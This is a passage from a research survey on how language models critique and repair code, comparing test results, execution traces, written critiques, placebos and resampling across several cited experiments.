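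A reader can often tell from the code how its running time grows with the size of the input. *CWM* (2025) describes a code model that ranked second on a public leaderboard for predicting this growth, although it did less well on memory. The benchmark consists of small, self-contained programs.

Predicting actual running times is harder, because they depend on the machine. In *Detecting Soft Errors in Parallel Software with LLM-tuned Instruction Duplication* (2026), a small model received the code of several parallel programs and their running times with one, two and four threads, and had to predict their times with eight and sixteen. The predicted times were inaccurate for most of the programs, but the model correctly predicted how performance would change between eight and sixteen threads.

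Even a measured running time does not transfer well from one setting to another. *EffiPair* (2026) lists five programs that a model wrote for one task. One reached the 30-second time limit, and the other four took between 88.5 and 1,086 milliseconds. The times changed when the experimenters measured the programs in another session, so the useful result was their order by speed. A critic can safely write that one program is much faster than another, but a figure such as 88.5 milliseconds applies only to a particular machine at a particular time.

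Programmers usually use a profiler to look for the cause of slow code. A function-level profiler records how often each function runs and how long it takes, both with and without the functions it calls (*SWE-fficiency*, 2025). When models try to speed up real projects, they often fall short of human experts because they change the wrong function.

A profiler does not always identify the right function either. *EffiHolmes* (2026) examines a slowdown in pandas, a Python library for data analysis, where joining certain tables took much longer than in earlier versions. An agent that started from the written complaint found the right function, `Index.join`, but did not recognise the cause inside it. An ordinary profiler pointed to the low-level sorting routine where the program spent its time, but the fix belonged elsewhere. Testing only one input size also could not show that this operation slowed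 down disproportionately as the tables grew. EffiHolmes therefore runs the program in two conditions, compares the traces and directs the model to the code that controls the slow routine.

These studies give the model a complaint, a set of timings or a request for faster code, so they don't show how often a current model would notice slow code during an ordinary review. Rankings of the code that models write don't show this either. *PerfArena* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the fastest solutions to a set of LeetCode problems, but a model that writes fast code may still overlook slow code written by someone else.

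### Faults in what is displayed

Suppose a web page has a button 100 pixels wide with the label "Confirm payment". The source code contains the width of the button and the words on it, but not how wide the words are. The browser calculates that from the font when it draws the page, and the label may not fit. A program can detect this by getting the position and size of every element from the browser and checking whether any overlap or stick out.

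A critic can also look at a screenshot. In *ScreenProof*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 2,765 phone screens. They created most of the faults by changing a page's code, so they knew exactly which element was wrong. General faults, such as overlapping elements, would be wrong in any design. Style faults, such as a sharp-cornered button on a page of rounded ones, made one element inconsistent with the rest. The models had to draw a box around each fault, and a finding counted only if the box closely matched the faulty element.

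| Model | General faults found | Style faults found | Real screens without faults, flagged | Generated screens without faults, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 38% | 41% | 18% | 18% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45% | 32% | 38% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49% | 49% | 62% | 82% |
| ProofJudge | 59% | 25% | 2% | 9% |

ProofJudge, a small model that Sun and colleagues trained for this task, raised few false alarms but missed three quarters of the style faults. A manual check of 481 items found that 85 had wrong reference answers, though removing those items hardly changed the scores.

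The models handled the vocabulary of design well, and the leading ones correctly answered at least 28 of 31 written questions about design. When Sun and colleagues drew a red box around each defect, the models identified 41 to 59 of 70. They did much worse when they had to find the defects themselves.

Sun and colleagues then tested whether the findings helped with repair. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol the code and a screenshot for each of 125 pages, 85 with one style fault and 40 with none. With no hint about the fault, it repaired 95% of the faulty pages but altered 12% of the good ones. With the correct finding, it again repaired 95% and left all the good pages alone. With Gemini 4 Argon's findings, it repaired only 55% and altered 15% of the good pages. Its instructions were to fix only the genuine problems among those reported, so a finding about the wrong element kept it from fixing the real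 fault.

The code was a good place to look for these faults. A corner radius is a number in the source, so the repairer could compare it with all the others and see that it differed. But the source does not contain the measurement that shows a label overflowing.

Li and Shi show that a judge relying on screenshots can miss faults of this second kind. A vision-language model judged 15 dense diagrams for academic papers and rated 14 of them perfect. A program that measured the position of every element found layout defects in 12. In one of the approved diagrams, two section titles were printed on top of each other. Li and Shi explain that the screenshots cut off anything outside the frame and that the model could not make out small overlaps. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the model's checklist covered the diagrams' content and not their geometry. The sample is also small, and Li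 and Shi chose diagrams that were hard to lay out.

Li and Shi also used the two instruments to guide revisions of slides and diagrams made by Claude Sonnet 4. A reviewer gave the model feedback based on either the measurements or a screenshot. Feedback from the measurements reduced the average number of defects by 73% on slides and 74% on diagrams. Feedback from the screenshots increased the number of defects on slides and seemed to make the diagrams worse too. Some improvement from the measurements was expected, because the measuring program also produced the final score. Li and Shi have not yet checked whether people prefer the revised versions.

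### Li and Shi's experiments with code

Li and Shi's theoretical argument concerns a model that criticises its own work. Let A* be the correct program, R the critique, Θ the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and X the prompt. If the critic has nothing else to go on, then

I(A*; R) ≤ I(A*; (Θ, X))

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The critique cannot contain more information about the correct program than the weights and the prompt already do. A test result can, because it comes from outside the model.

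Li and Shi caution that this inequality limits information but does not directly limit program quality. The inequality also ignores the effort of calculation. For example, the result of (1e16 + 1) - 1e16 follows from the expression and the rules of floating point, which a model may already know. Running the expression therefore adds no information in this sense, but it spares the reader a calculation they might get wrong. A test does add information when it contains an expected answer that the prompt did not specify.

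Their main experiment used 15 difficult programming tasks and a May 2025 version of Claude Sonnet 4, which is far behind current models. They compared four ways to use a fixed number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The model could reason for longer before answering. It could write several independent programs, from which they chose one that passed the tests (best-of-N sampling). It could also revise its own program after seeing the test results, either alone or with a second copy of the model as reviewer. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

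| Method | 1,000 tokens | 5,000 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer reasoning | 60.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Best-of-N sampling | 80.0% | 77.8% | 86.7% |
| Revision with test results | 57.8% | 93.3% | 97.8% |
| Revision with test results and a reviewer | 62.2% | 91.1% | 100% |

Sampling was the best method on the smallest budget. On the largest, it levelled off at 13 of the 15 tasks, while revision with a reviewer solved all 15 in each of three runs. Both methods had access to the same tests, but sampling used them only to choose among finished programs, while in the revision loop the model could see which input had failed and the correct answer.

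Li and Shi conclude that sampling had reached a ceiling, because a selector cannot choose a program that the model never writes. Three budgets are too few to establish this, especially as the score was still rising between the last two. The 100% also needs careful interpretation, because the same tests guided the revisions and decided the final score. Without separate hidden tests, the experiment cannot show whether the revised programs were right in general. Feedback from the tests did help other models too, raising GPT-5 from 80% to 100% and Qwen3-235B from 71% to 93%.

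In a second experiment, Li and Shi tested the coverage principle directly, using the same 15 tasks and model and changing only what the reviewer received. One reviewer saw only the code. Another also saw the output of a linter, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in source code without running it. A third saw the code and the error output of the failed test.

| What the reviewer received | Solved before review | Solved after review | Average rounds |
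|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 10 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.07 |
| Code and linter output | 11 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 2.07 |
| Code and test output | 11 of 15 | 14 of 15 | 1.53 |

The linter added nothing, as the principle predicts, because the errors were in how the programs behaved, not in patterns a linter recognises. But the results for plain critique and test output differed by only one task, and each came from a single run. Both reviewers gained three tasks from their different starting points. So this experiment does not show that execution feedback repairs more programs than written critique does.

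The comparison suggests that execution feedback requires fewer tokens. The reviewer with test output used about 2,600 tokens per task, while each of the others used about 7,100. Li and Shi attribute the difference to the failed test, which showed the model what to fix, whereas a reviewer with only the code had to guess. They have not yet tested the principle in the opposite case, with errors that a linter can detect.

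## What does a failing test tell a repairer that a description does not?

A failing test gives a repairer an input on which the program fails and, usually, the correct output for that input. A description can contain the same facts, and Ray and Goyal's text games suggest that such facts help about as much in prose as in a structured record. But a critic who has only read the program can be wrong about what it does, whereas a test result comes from running it. Information theory can be used to compare how much different kinds of feedback reveal about a fault, and repair experiments show how much of that information models use.

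### Measuring what feedback reveals

Adnan and Kuhn treat the location of a fault as an unknown, L, and measure uncertainty about it in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the fault could be on any of 32 lines with equal probability, five such questions are enough to find it, because each can halve the number of lines left. Information theorists call this uncertainty entropy. For n equally likely possibilities it is

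H(L) = log₂ n

and it is lower when some lines are more suspect than others.

Mutual information is the average amount by which feedback reduces this uncertainty:

I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

Here o is the feedback, and H(L | o) is the average uncertainty that remains after the repairer sees it. Learning which half of the 32 lines contains the fault reduces this uncertainty by one bit.

The three-lowest-numbers task shows how the kinds of execution feedback compare. A correct program removes zero and the negative numbers, sorts the rest from low to high and adds the first three. Suppose a repairer knows only that a program has one of four equally likely faults and that a test will run it on [-1, 0, 5, 6, 7], where the right answer is 18.

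| Fault | Numbers added | Output | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | -1, 0, 5 | 4 | Fail |
| Removes negatives but keeps zero | 0, 5, 6 | 11 | Fail |
| Adds only the first two numbers | 5, 6 | 11 | Fail |
| Sorts from high to low | 7, 6, 5 | 18 | Pass |

If four faults are equally likely, the repairer starts with two bits of uncertainty about which one is present. The pass-or-fail verdict removes 0.81 bits on average, since a failure still leaves three candidates. The output removes 1.5 bits on average, because two of the faults produce 11 and the other two each produce a different answer. The trace removes both bits, because each fault puts different numbers into the sum.

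The same order holds for any program. Write τ for the trace, y for the output and b for the verdict. The output is the last value in the trace, so a repairer who has the trace already has the output, and H(L | τ) = H(L | τ, y). Extra knowledge cannot raise average uncertainty, so H(L | τ, y) is at most H(L | y). Comparing the output with the expected answer produces the verdict, and the same reasoning shows that H(L | y) is at most H(L | b). Subtracting each of these from H(L) gives

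I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, by which processing a signal can lose information about its source but cannot create any. The verdict has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information.

In practice a verdict is usually worth far less. Suppose a repairer is choosing among 1,000 candidate edits, of which one is correct. Finding it takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, so ten questions that each halved the field would do. Trying a single edit is a poor question by comparison, because the answer is almost certain to be no. With p = 1/1,000, the expected information is

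−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) ≈ 0.011 bits

and a failed attempt, which eliminates one edit, lowers the uncertainty by only 0.0014 bits. Someone who tried the edits in random order would need about 500 attempts on average. Models often repair a program in a handful of attempts, so most of their guidance has to come from what they already know about likely mistakes or from feedback richer than a verdict.

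### Why a wrong answer is harder to locate than a crash

A fault causes a visible failure only if the program runs the faulty line, the line produces a wrong value, and that value affects the result. A crash usually stops the program at the second step, so the error message shows a line close to the fault. The test detects a wrong answer only after the third step, when it compares the output with the expected one. The message then shows the line of the test that made the comparison, which is the same line wherever the fault is.

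Wrong answers therefore accumulate as a repair loop goes on. Adnan and Kuhn had models write a program and then repair it up to five times using error messages. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that use many software libraries, 79% of the remaining failures were failed assertions (tests whose comparison came out wrong). The share was 93% on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and all 40 remaining failures on HumanEval were failed assertions.

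### What a critic can add without running the program

A model that criticises its own program from the code and the task alone adds no new observation, as Li and Shi's inequality implies. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against counting a critique as outside evidence just because it came from a separate model call. Such a critic can still help if it notices a consequence of the code that the repairer overlooked, and a different model may also know things that the repairer doesn't. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of methods that use language as feedback, cites work in which a separately trained critic improved reasoning more than self-critique did.

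A critic who names the right edit out of 1,000 supplies about ten bits, while a verdict of right or wrong supplies at most one. But the repairer does not know whether the diagnosis is correct. *DIANOIA* (2026), which describes a system of cooperating models, includes a proof that if a written verdict is sometimes wrong, it always leaves doubt about whether an answer is right, while complete and deterministic execution leaves none. For example, if half of all programs are correct and a critic misjudges a tenth of the correct programs and a tenth of the incorrect ones, its verdict carries 0.53 bits instead of one. Execution is rarely complete in practice, because few test suites cover everything a program should do.

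*FeedbackEval* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of knowing the answer when writing a critique. Five models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek-R1, tried to repair faulty Python programs after one piece of feedback. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote two sets of critiques, one with only the information a reviewer would have and the other with a correct solution as well.

| Feedback | Programs repaired |
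|---|---|
| Critique by a model that had not seen a solution | 48.8% |
| "The code is wrong. Please fix it." | 53.1% |
| Test results | 57.9% |
| Critique by a model that had seen a solution | 62.9% |

When the model knew the answer, its critiques did better than test results, but when it did not, they did worse than an empty complaint. This is evidence against the idea that English describes these bugs poorly. It also shows that a critique can do harm, since a repairer who follows a wrong diagnosis may abandon a better idea of its own. The 62.9% does not indicate what an ordinary reviewer would achieve, because a critic that can see the solution can nearly dictate it.

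*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of this work. In Python, GPT-4o repaired 60.4% of the programs with test results and 50.2% with critiques from a model that had not seen a solution. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 66.6% and 56.0%. But tests had no such advantage on 50 logic bugs in Java. GPT-4o-mini repaired 43 of those with the empty complaint, 41 with test results and 37 with critiques, and none of these differences was statistically significant. Lalonde and colleagues suspect that tests lost their advantage because the Java testing tool's messages were terse. Their tests checked whether a condition was true, so a failure revealed little beyond the verdict. GPT-4o-mini may also have recognised the bugs easily, as it had created them.

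### Information that the reader cannot use

Like Li and Shi's inequality, this one leaves out the effort of calculation. In Adnan and Kuhn's example, a model that simulates each step of a program correctly 98% of the time has about a 36% chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake. With a trace, the model can look up the values and only has to judge whether they make sense.

But in a long trace the relevant number may be hard to find among hundreds of others, so the kind of feedback with the most information will not always lead to the most repairs.

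Human beginners have similar trouble, as Heickal and Lan (2026) found in *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming*. They followed 215 students on a Python course, who always learned whether their programs had passed the instructors' tests. After a failed submission, students also received either a short written hint from GPT-4o-mini, a test case that the same model had written to expose the fault, or nothing more. The odds of eventually solving a problem were 2.3 times as high with hints as with no extra help, but test cases made no significant difference.

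Many of those test cases were bad, however. The model wrote them from the problem and the student's code, so it was guessing the expected answers. Only 66% exposed a fault in the student's code and agreed with the reference solution. The reference solution also failed another 24%, which means their expected answers were wrong, and the remaining 10% revealed no fault. Even the valid tests were not associated with fewer further submissions. Heickal and Lan think that beginners lack the debugging skills to work back from a counterexample to its cause, a step that a hint does for them. They describe their results as associations because students received feedback only after failing.

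### Traces compared with resampling

Adnan and Kuhn tested their argument on the wrong answers that ordinary repair had failed to fix. They used four Qwen2.5 models from 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. For each unsolved case, a model either restarted the repair loop, this time with traces, or wrote six new programs with no feedback. Both methods were limited to six programs per case.

The traces took the form of comments beside the code, much like what a programmer sees when pausing a program at every line. Here is a simplified example for a function that should add up the even numbers in [3, 4, 6]:

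```
total = 0                  # total: 0
for n in nums:             # n: 3, 4, 6
    if n % 2 == 1:         # true for the first number only
        total = total + n  # total: 3
```

The prompt also contained the failing input, the expected output (10) and the actual output (3). The comments show that the program added 3 and skipped 4 and 6, which points directly to the faulty condition.

| Benchmark | Unsolved cases | Solved by resampling | Solved with one trace | Solved with a trace for every failed test |
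|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 1,014 | 227 (22.4%) | 299 (29.5%) | 261 (25.7%) |
| HumanEval | 40 | 20 (50.0%) | 21 (52.5%) | 18 (45.0%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 449 | 29 (6.5%) | 22 (4.9%) | 20 (4.5%) |

Adnan and Kuhn's abstract gives a repair rate of 26.7% for one trace on BigCodeBench, but their detailed results list 299 repairs among 1,014 cases, which is 29.5%. The four models' counts add up to 299, and only the 29.5% rate fits the reported rise in accuracy on the whole benchmark, from 71.9% to 78.4%.

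On BigCodeBench, traces beat resampling for all four models. The largest model solved 58 of its 214 cases with traces and 34 by resampling. The gap was narrower for the smallest, which solved 93 of its 320 cases with traces and 84 by resampling. Adnan and Kuhn suggest that a capable model gains more from new information because it tends to write the same wrong program when it starts again. The overall benefit was modest, because resampling alone would have brought accuracy on the whole benchmark to 76.8%.

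The experiment had no comparison group that restarted the loop with ordinary error messages, which for these tests already contained the input and both outputs. The result therefore shows that feedback with a trace beat resampling on BigCodeBench, but not how much of the gain came from the trace. Adnan and Kuhn also ran each configuration only once, so they could not measure how much the counts vary by chance.

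On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, resampling solved slightly more cases, though the difference could easily be chance. LiveCodeBench's hidden tests partly explain this result, because they show only that a program failed. After ordinary repair, 27.8% of the unsolved programs passed every public test, so a model trying to improve them received at most a pass/fail result and no trace.

But traces did not help with the public tests either, where the failing input was visible. With one trace, 28.5% of programs passed them all, almost the same as before. Adnan and Kuhn explain this by saying that competitive programmers fail more often by choosing the wrong algorithm or misreading a constraint than by making a slip in the code. A trace of the wrong algorithm shows the program doing what its author intended. This explanation fits the results, but they did not classify the failures by cause, so it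 remains a hypothesis. On the evidence so far, a trace can help only if the failing input is visible, and it probably helps more with coding slips than with a wrong algorithm or a misread constraint.

Adding more traces worsened results on all three benchmarks. It also used more tokens. On BigCodeBench, a prompt with one trace was about 15% longer than an ordinary repair prompt, but the models needed 16% fewer calls, so the total number of tokens fell by 3.9%. With a trace for every failed test, the total rose by 28.2%.

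### Comparing real feedback with a placebo

When a model repairs a program after seeing a failed test, something other than the test may explain the repair, because the model has also had another attempt, a longer prompt and an instruction to try something different. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, used a placebo to separate the effect of the test from these other influences.

The study tested three small code models, with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, on Python tasks from extended versions of HumanEval and another benchmark, MBPP. İşcan selected 290 cases in which a model had written eight programs, none of which passed the public tests. Each case was then tried under five conditions, with four new programs per condition. A case counted as solved under a condition if at least one of the four programs passed both the public tests and a further set that never appeared in a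 prompt.

| What the model received besides the task | Cases solved, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Its failed program and up to six failed test cases | 26 |
| Up to six failed test cases, without the program | 15 |
| Its failed program and general advice (placebo) | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The placebo replaced the failed test cases with the same number of general statements about what a solution should do. The program, the layout and the instruction to write a corrected solution stayed the same. With the real tests, the models solved 22 cases that they failed with the placebo, and they failed 7 that they solved with the placebo. İşcan planned this comparison in advance, and the difference is unlikely to have arisen by chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple comparisons). The content of the tests therefore seems to have helped, although the two prompts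 also differed in length and vocabulary.

Models did much worse when shown their failed program without the test cases than they did with resampling. To check whether the instruction caused this, İşcan ran a sixth condition that gave the instruction but no code. The models solved 23 cases, close to the 26 with resampling. The drop therefore came from either the failed program or the length it added to the prompt, and the experiment could not separate these two causes.

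The test cases only made up for this harm. Resampling and the full feedback each solved 26 cases, but only 6 of these were the same, so a user who ran both methods would have solved 46. The equal totals therefore do not mean that the feedback had no effect.

Later trials weaken the evidence that the content of the feedback mattered. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo came out slightly ahead of the real test cases. İşcan then tried 69 cases in which the failed program had passed at least a third of the public tests, the group where feedback had looked most promising. Real test cases beat the placebo by a net of one case, as did a record of the program's actual outputs and errors. Samples of this size could miss a moderate benefit. The models are also tiny by current standards, so the study is more useful for its design than as a guide to what current models can do. Most other repair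 experiments do not check whether irrelevant text of the same shape would have worked as well.

### Adding a counterexample to a written requirement

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a much stronger model, made good use of counterexamples in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (Hall and Eiers, 2026). It answered 65 questions about what a hemodialysis machine, which filters a patient's blood, must do in a given situation according to its safety requirements. It did not write or repair any code, so the results bear on program repair only by analogy.

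Hall and Eiers first had the model translate 64 written requirements into logic. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then checked each answer. It looked for a state of the machine that satisfied the requirements and the situation in the question but contradicted the answer. If it found such a counterexample, the model had up to five chances to correct itself.

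| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final answers correct, of 65 |
|---|---|
| None | 36 (55.4%) |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 38 (58.5%) |
| The requirements that the answer violated | 52 (80.0%) |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 64 (98.5%) |

In all four conditions, between 46% and 54% of the first answers were correct, so most of the differences arose during correction. The general message, which amounts to a verdict, helped very little, as the information argument suggests. Naming the violated requirement in words accounted for a large part of the improvement, and the counterexample then eliminated nearly all the remaining errors.

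It is less clear how far this favours counterexamples over descriptions. Every model that received a counterexample also received the requirement, so Hall and Eiers can say that the two together beat the requirement alone, but not how well a counterexample would work by itself. The counterexamples may also have nearly given the answers away. Suppose an alarm must sound once the machine has delivered more than 400 ml of fluid in one dose, and the model answers that the alarm stays off at 450 ml. Any state that satisfies the requirements at that volume has the alarm on, so the counterexample contains the correct answer. A failed unit test also contains the correct answer, but only for one input. The solver that supplied the feedback also marked the final answers, so an error in the logical translation would have gone unnoticed in both.

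### Models that repeat the failure they have seen

Most coding agents keep a record of what they have tried, so a failed attempt stays in the prompt along with its error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that this can make small models more likely to repeat the failed attempt. The study covered six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so Gumaan could measure how likely each model was to write a particular failed action before and after it appeared in the record.

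Most of the measurements concern tool calls, short commands that do things like look up a contact or write a file. Gumaan compared the failed call with the correct one and two other wrong ones. The average probability of choosing the failed call rose from 0.06 before the failure to 0.54 after it. When the models always wrote the most probable next token, they produced the exact failed call in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

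To check whether the models had misunderstood the error message, Gumaan replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that the system had recorded the call. About 83% of the increase remained, so most of it came from having the failed call in the prompt. Language models tend to copy text they have just seen, and here that tendency outweighed the warning that the text was wrong.

Gumaan tested program repair on three of the six models, using short Python functions with one deliberate mistake each and real output from the Python interpreter. The error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program, but the pull towards copying it was many times stronger. Per token, the overall effect was about as large as with tool calls.

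Replacing the failed call with a short description of what went wrong removed 76% of the increase. A bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came mainly from removing the text of the call. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls had no measurable effect on the probability. In a further trial, Gumaan had a half-billion-parameter model work through 24 tasks on its own and counted how many of its failed actions exactly repeated earlier ones.

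| Treatment of failed calls | Failed actions that were exact repeats |
|---|---|
| Left in the record, as usual | 31% |
| Replaced with a description | 16% |
| Left in the record, with exact repeats blocked | 8% |
| Deleted from the record | 80% |

Deleting the failure did worst because it restored the prompt that had led to the failure. The model always chose the most probable continuation, so it usually wrote the same call again. Resampling avoids this by choosing among continuations at random. None of the three changes to the usual record raised the number of tasks solved, because a model that stops repeating one mistake can still make another.

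The effect was weaker in the larger model of each family, and Gumaan tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters. Adnan and Kuhn's larger models still resubmitted exactly the same program in 28% of their repair attempts on BigCodeBench when they received ordinary error messages. The figure fell to 8% with a trace written into the program, even though the failed code was still in the prompt.

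## When does written critique stop helping a model to write better code?

Written critique stops helping when the critic is wrong about the program, when the repairer cannot act on correct advice, or when a fresh attempt would work as well with the same compute. Experiments from 2023 showed all three problems. Stronger models and specially trained critics have since made them less severe, but the successful training methods still need a way to check the results, which for code usually means running tests.

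### Training a model on human criticism

Chen, Scheurer and colleagues wanted a model to learn from criticism during training and then write better programs without needing any. Their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has five steps:

1. A model writes programs for a set of tasks, and a computer runs the unit tests to find the ones that fail.
2. People describe what is wrong with a failed program and how to fix it.
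3. A second model, trained to act on such comments, reads the task, the failed program and the feedback, and writes repairs.
4. The computer runs the tests again and discards every repair that fails.
5. The first model trains on the remaining repairs, with only the task description as its prompt.

The model was CodeGen-Mono, a 2022 model with 6.1 billion parameters. The tasks came from MBPP, a set of 974 Python exercises for beginners, each with three unit tests. CodeGen-Mono wrote 30 programs per task, and on 321 tasks all 30 failed. Paid annotators picked a failed program that looked easy to correct, wrote feedback on it and repaired it themselves. Each annotation took 27 minutes on average and cost $23.

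A second copy of CodeGen-Mono learned to repair programs from 44 of these examples. Given human feedback on 128 other tasks, it produced at least one correct repair for 78 of them. The final model was trained only on those 78 repairs. The table compares this model with copies of CodeGen-Mono trained on other solutions, using 100 held-out tasks.

| Training programs | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
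| None | 26% | 59% |
| MBPP's reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Repairs written by people | 33% | 68% |
| The second model's repairs, from human feedback | 36% | 68% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own feedback (one example in the prompt) | 19% | 55% |
| InstructGPT's repairs, from its own feedback (two examples in the prompt) | 25% | 59% |

A gain of ten points from 78 short programs is large. The three-point lead over human repairs is much less certain because there were only 100 test tasks. Surprisingly, the reference solutions lowered pass@1 even though they were all correct. Chen and colleagues suspect that these solutions were too unlike CodeGen-Mono's own code, and they found that the model assigned very low probability to more of them. If they are right, part of the benefit came from training on correct programs in a familiar style, which the feedback helped produce. They did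 not train a comparison model on CodeGen-Mono's own correct programs for easier tasks, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on criticism.

This success of verbal supervision already depended on running the code against tests. Only 19% of the second model's repairs passed, so about four fifths of the training programs would have been wrong without the filter in the fourth step. The annotators' repairs also had to pass the tests.

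The content of the feedback did matter. In an earlier trial, Chen and colleagues gave the original CodeGen-Mono failed programs and human feedback on them, and its repairs reached a pass@10 of 13.8%. When they shuffled the feedback so that each comment described a different program, pass@10 fell to 4.0%. After training on the 44 examples, the model reached 47% with correctly matched feedback. People had written the feedback in the same way throughout, so most of the gain from 13.8% to 47% must come from the model getting better at repair.

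InstructGPT's poor results are harder to interpret, because it wrote both the feedback and the repairs. But a manual check of 50 comments from each source suggests that its feedback was weak. It identified nothing to fix in 14% of the faulty programs, and another 8% of its comments were unrelated to the code. The human comments were almost three times as long and addressed 1.8 bugs on average, compared with 1.1 for InstructGPT. Increasing the number of tasks with InstructGPT feedback from 50 to 200 helped only modestly.

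### Feedback that names several bugs

The second model succeeded less often when the feedback addressed more bugs. The cause could be a limit of language, a weakness of that model or the difficulty of the programs.

Language is the least likely cause. Someone who can describe two faults separately can put both descriptions in one message. For example, these two comments on the three-lowest-numbers program are as clear together as they would be alone: "Ignore zero and negative numbers. Sort a copy of the list, so that the caller's list keeps its order."

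A repairer can still fail more often when it has more to do. If it makes each correction successfully 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will fix both of two bugs 49% of the time and all three of three bugs 34% of the time, even with perfect feedback. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which CodeGen models followed instructions better when the instructions were spread over several turns, and they suggest splitting feedback into steps. This would help only if the repairer was the problem.

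Programs with more bugs are also likely to come from harder tasks. Chen and colleagues compared different programs, so they could not separate the effect of task difficulty from the repairer's weakness. A cleaner experiment would take programs with two known faults and describe the faults either in one message or one at a time. If the repairer did better with one at a time, program difficulty could not explain the difference.

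Stronger models have reduced the problem but not removed it. *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (2026), which discusses models as recent as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, found that bugs involving several faulty lines or several kinds of edit remain harder to repair than simple ones. *BRIEF* (2026) gave repair systems an explicit account of the intended repair, assessed against evidence, and tested this on 835 bugs from real Java projects. In one system running on GPT-6-Luna, correct repairs rose from 54 to 202 for bugs that needed a change in one place, and from 5 to 54 for bugs that needed changes in several places.

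Better guidance therefore brought the largest relative gain on the more complicated repairs, though the system still fixed a larger share of the bugs that needed a change in only one place. These categories don't exactly match those of Chen and colleagues, because one mistake can require changes in several places. But a clearer account of what to change produced so many additional repairs that it is harder to attribute their result on programs with many bugs to the feedback being in English.

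### When a fresh attempt works as well

Written critique can also help at the time of use, when a model criticises and repairs its own program. In 2023, Olausson and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama on HumanEval and on APPS, a set of problems from coding competitions and interviews. They found that the gains were modest once they accounted for the extra computation that repair requires.

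When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for an APPS task and repaired each one once, its pass rate was 5% higher, in relative terms, than with 20 fresh programs. When it instead wrote two programs and repaired each ten times, its pass rate was 3% lower than with the same number of fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from repair on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the hardest problems.

Olausson and colleagues explain that when a task's programs are easy to repair, the task is usually also easy to solve from scratch, so a model that is better at repair is compared against a stronger baseline. Variety among the first programs mattered more than repeated repairs, because it raised the chance that at least one program was close to correct. When a program's approach cannot work, critiquing it repeatedly may help less than trying a new approach.

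More recent comparisons suggest that the result depends on the strength of the model. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on 378 MBPP tasks with extra tests. After a failure, a model had up to eight more attempts. Like İşcan's study, the experiment included a placebo. In another condition, the model had to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program.

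| What the model received after a failure | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task only (resampling) | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Its failed program and a notice that it was wrong (placebo) | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Its failed program and the test result | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with a written diagnosis first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Resampling clearly beat the written diagnosis for the smallest model. For the largest, the diagnosis scored 0.8 points higher than resampling, a difference that could easily be chance, and used 2.5 times as many tokens. For the smallest model, repair with test results scored 12.2 points higher than a baseline with no retries, but the comparison with resampling shows that extra attempts account for all of that gain.

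Verma attributes the harm to anchoring, which resembles the copying that Gumaan measured. When the models could see a failed program, between 33% and 68% of their retries were nearly identical to it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Asking for a written diagnosis reduced the near copies by about a third, so putting the error into words did help the models write something different, but not enough to justify asking for one.

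Seeing a failed program did less harm to stronger models. The harm was 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that initially solved 20% of the tasks and 1.9 points for the Qwen model that solved 71%. Verma suggests that a stronger model's failed program is a better starting point. Six configurations are too few to establish a precise relationship, but the trend held across two families of models.

*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) compared repair with resampling in larger models on HumanEval. Each method had five attempts, and the model doing the repair received the error message after each failure.

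| Model | Solved by repair | Solved by resampling | Tokens for repair | Tokens for resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% | 79.9% | 195,000 | 219,000 |
| Qwen3 32B | 92.7% | 92.7% | 102,000 | 223,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.6% | 86.0% | 155,000 | 255,000 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.3% | 90.9% | 112,000 | 231,000 |

Repair did worse than resampling only with the smallest model, and it used fewer tokens in every case. But the two methods also differed in how they chose tokens, since the repairer always took the most probable one and resampling chose with some randomness. Repair's lead with Llama 3.3 70B was four problems, so the evidence that it saves tokens is stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

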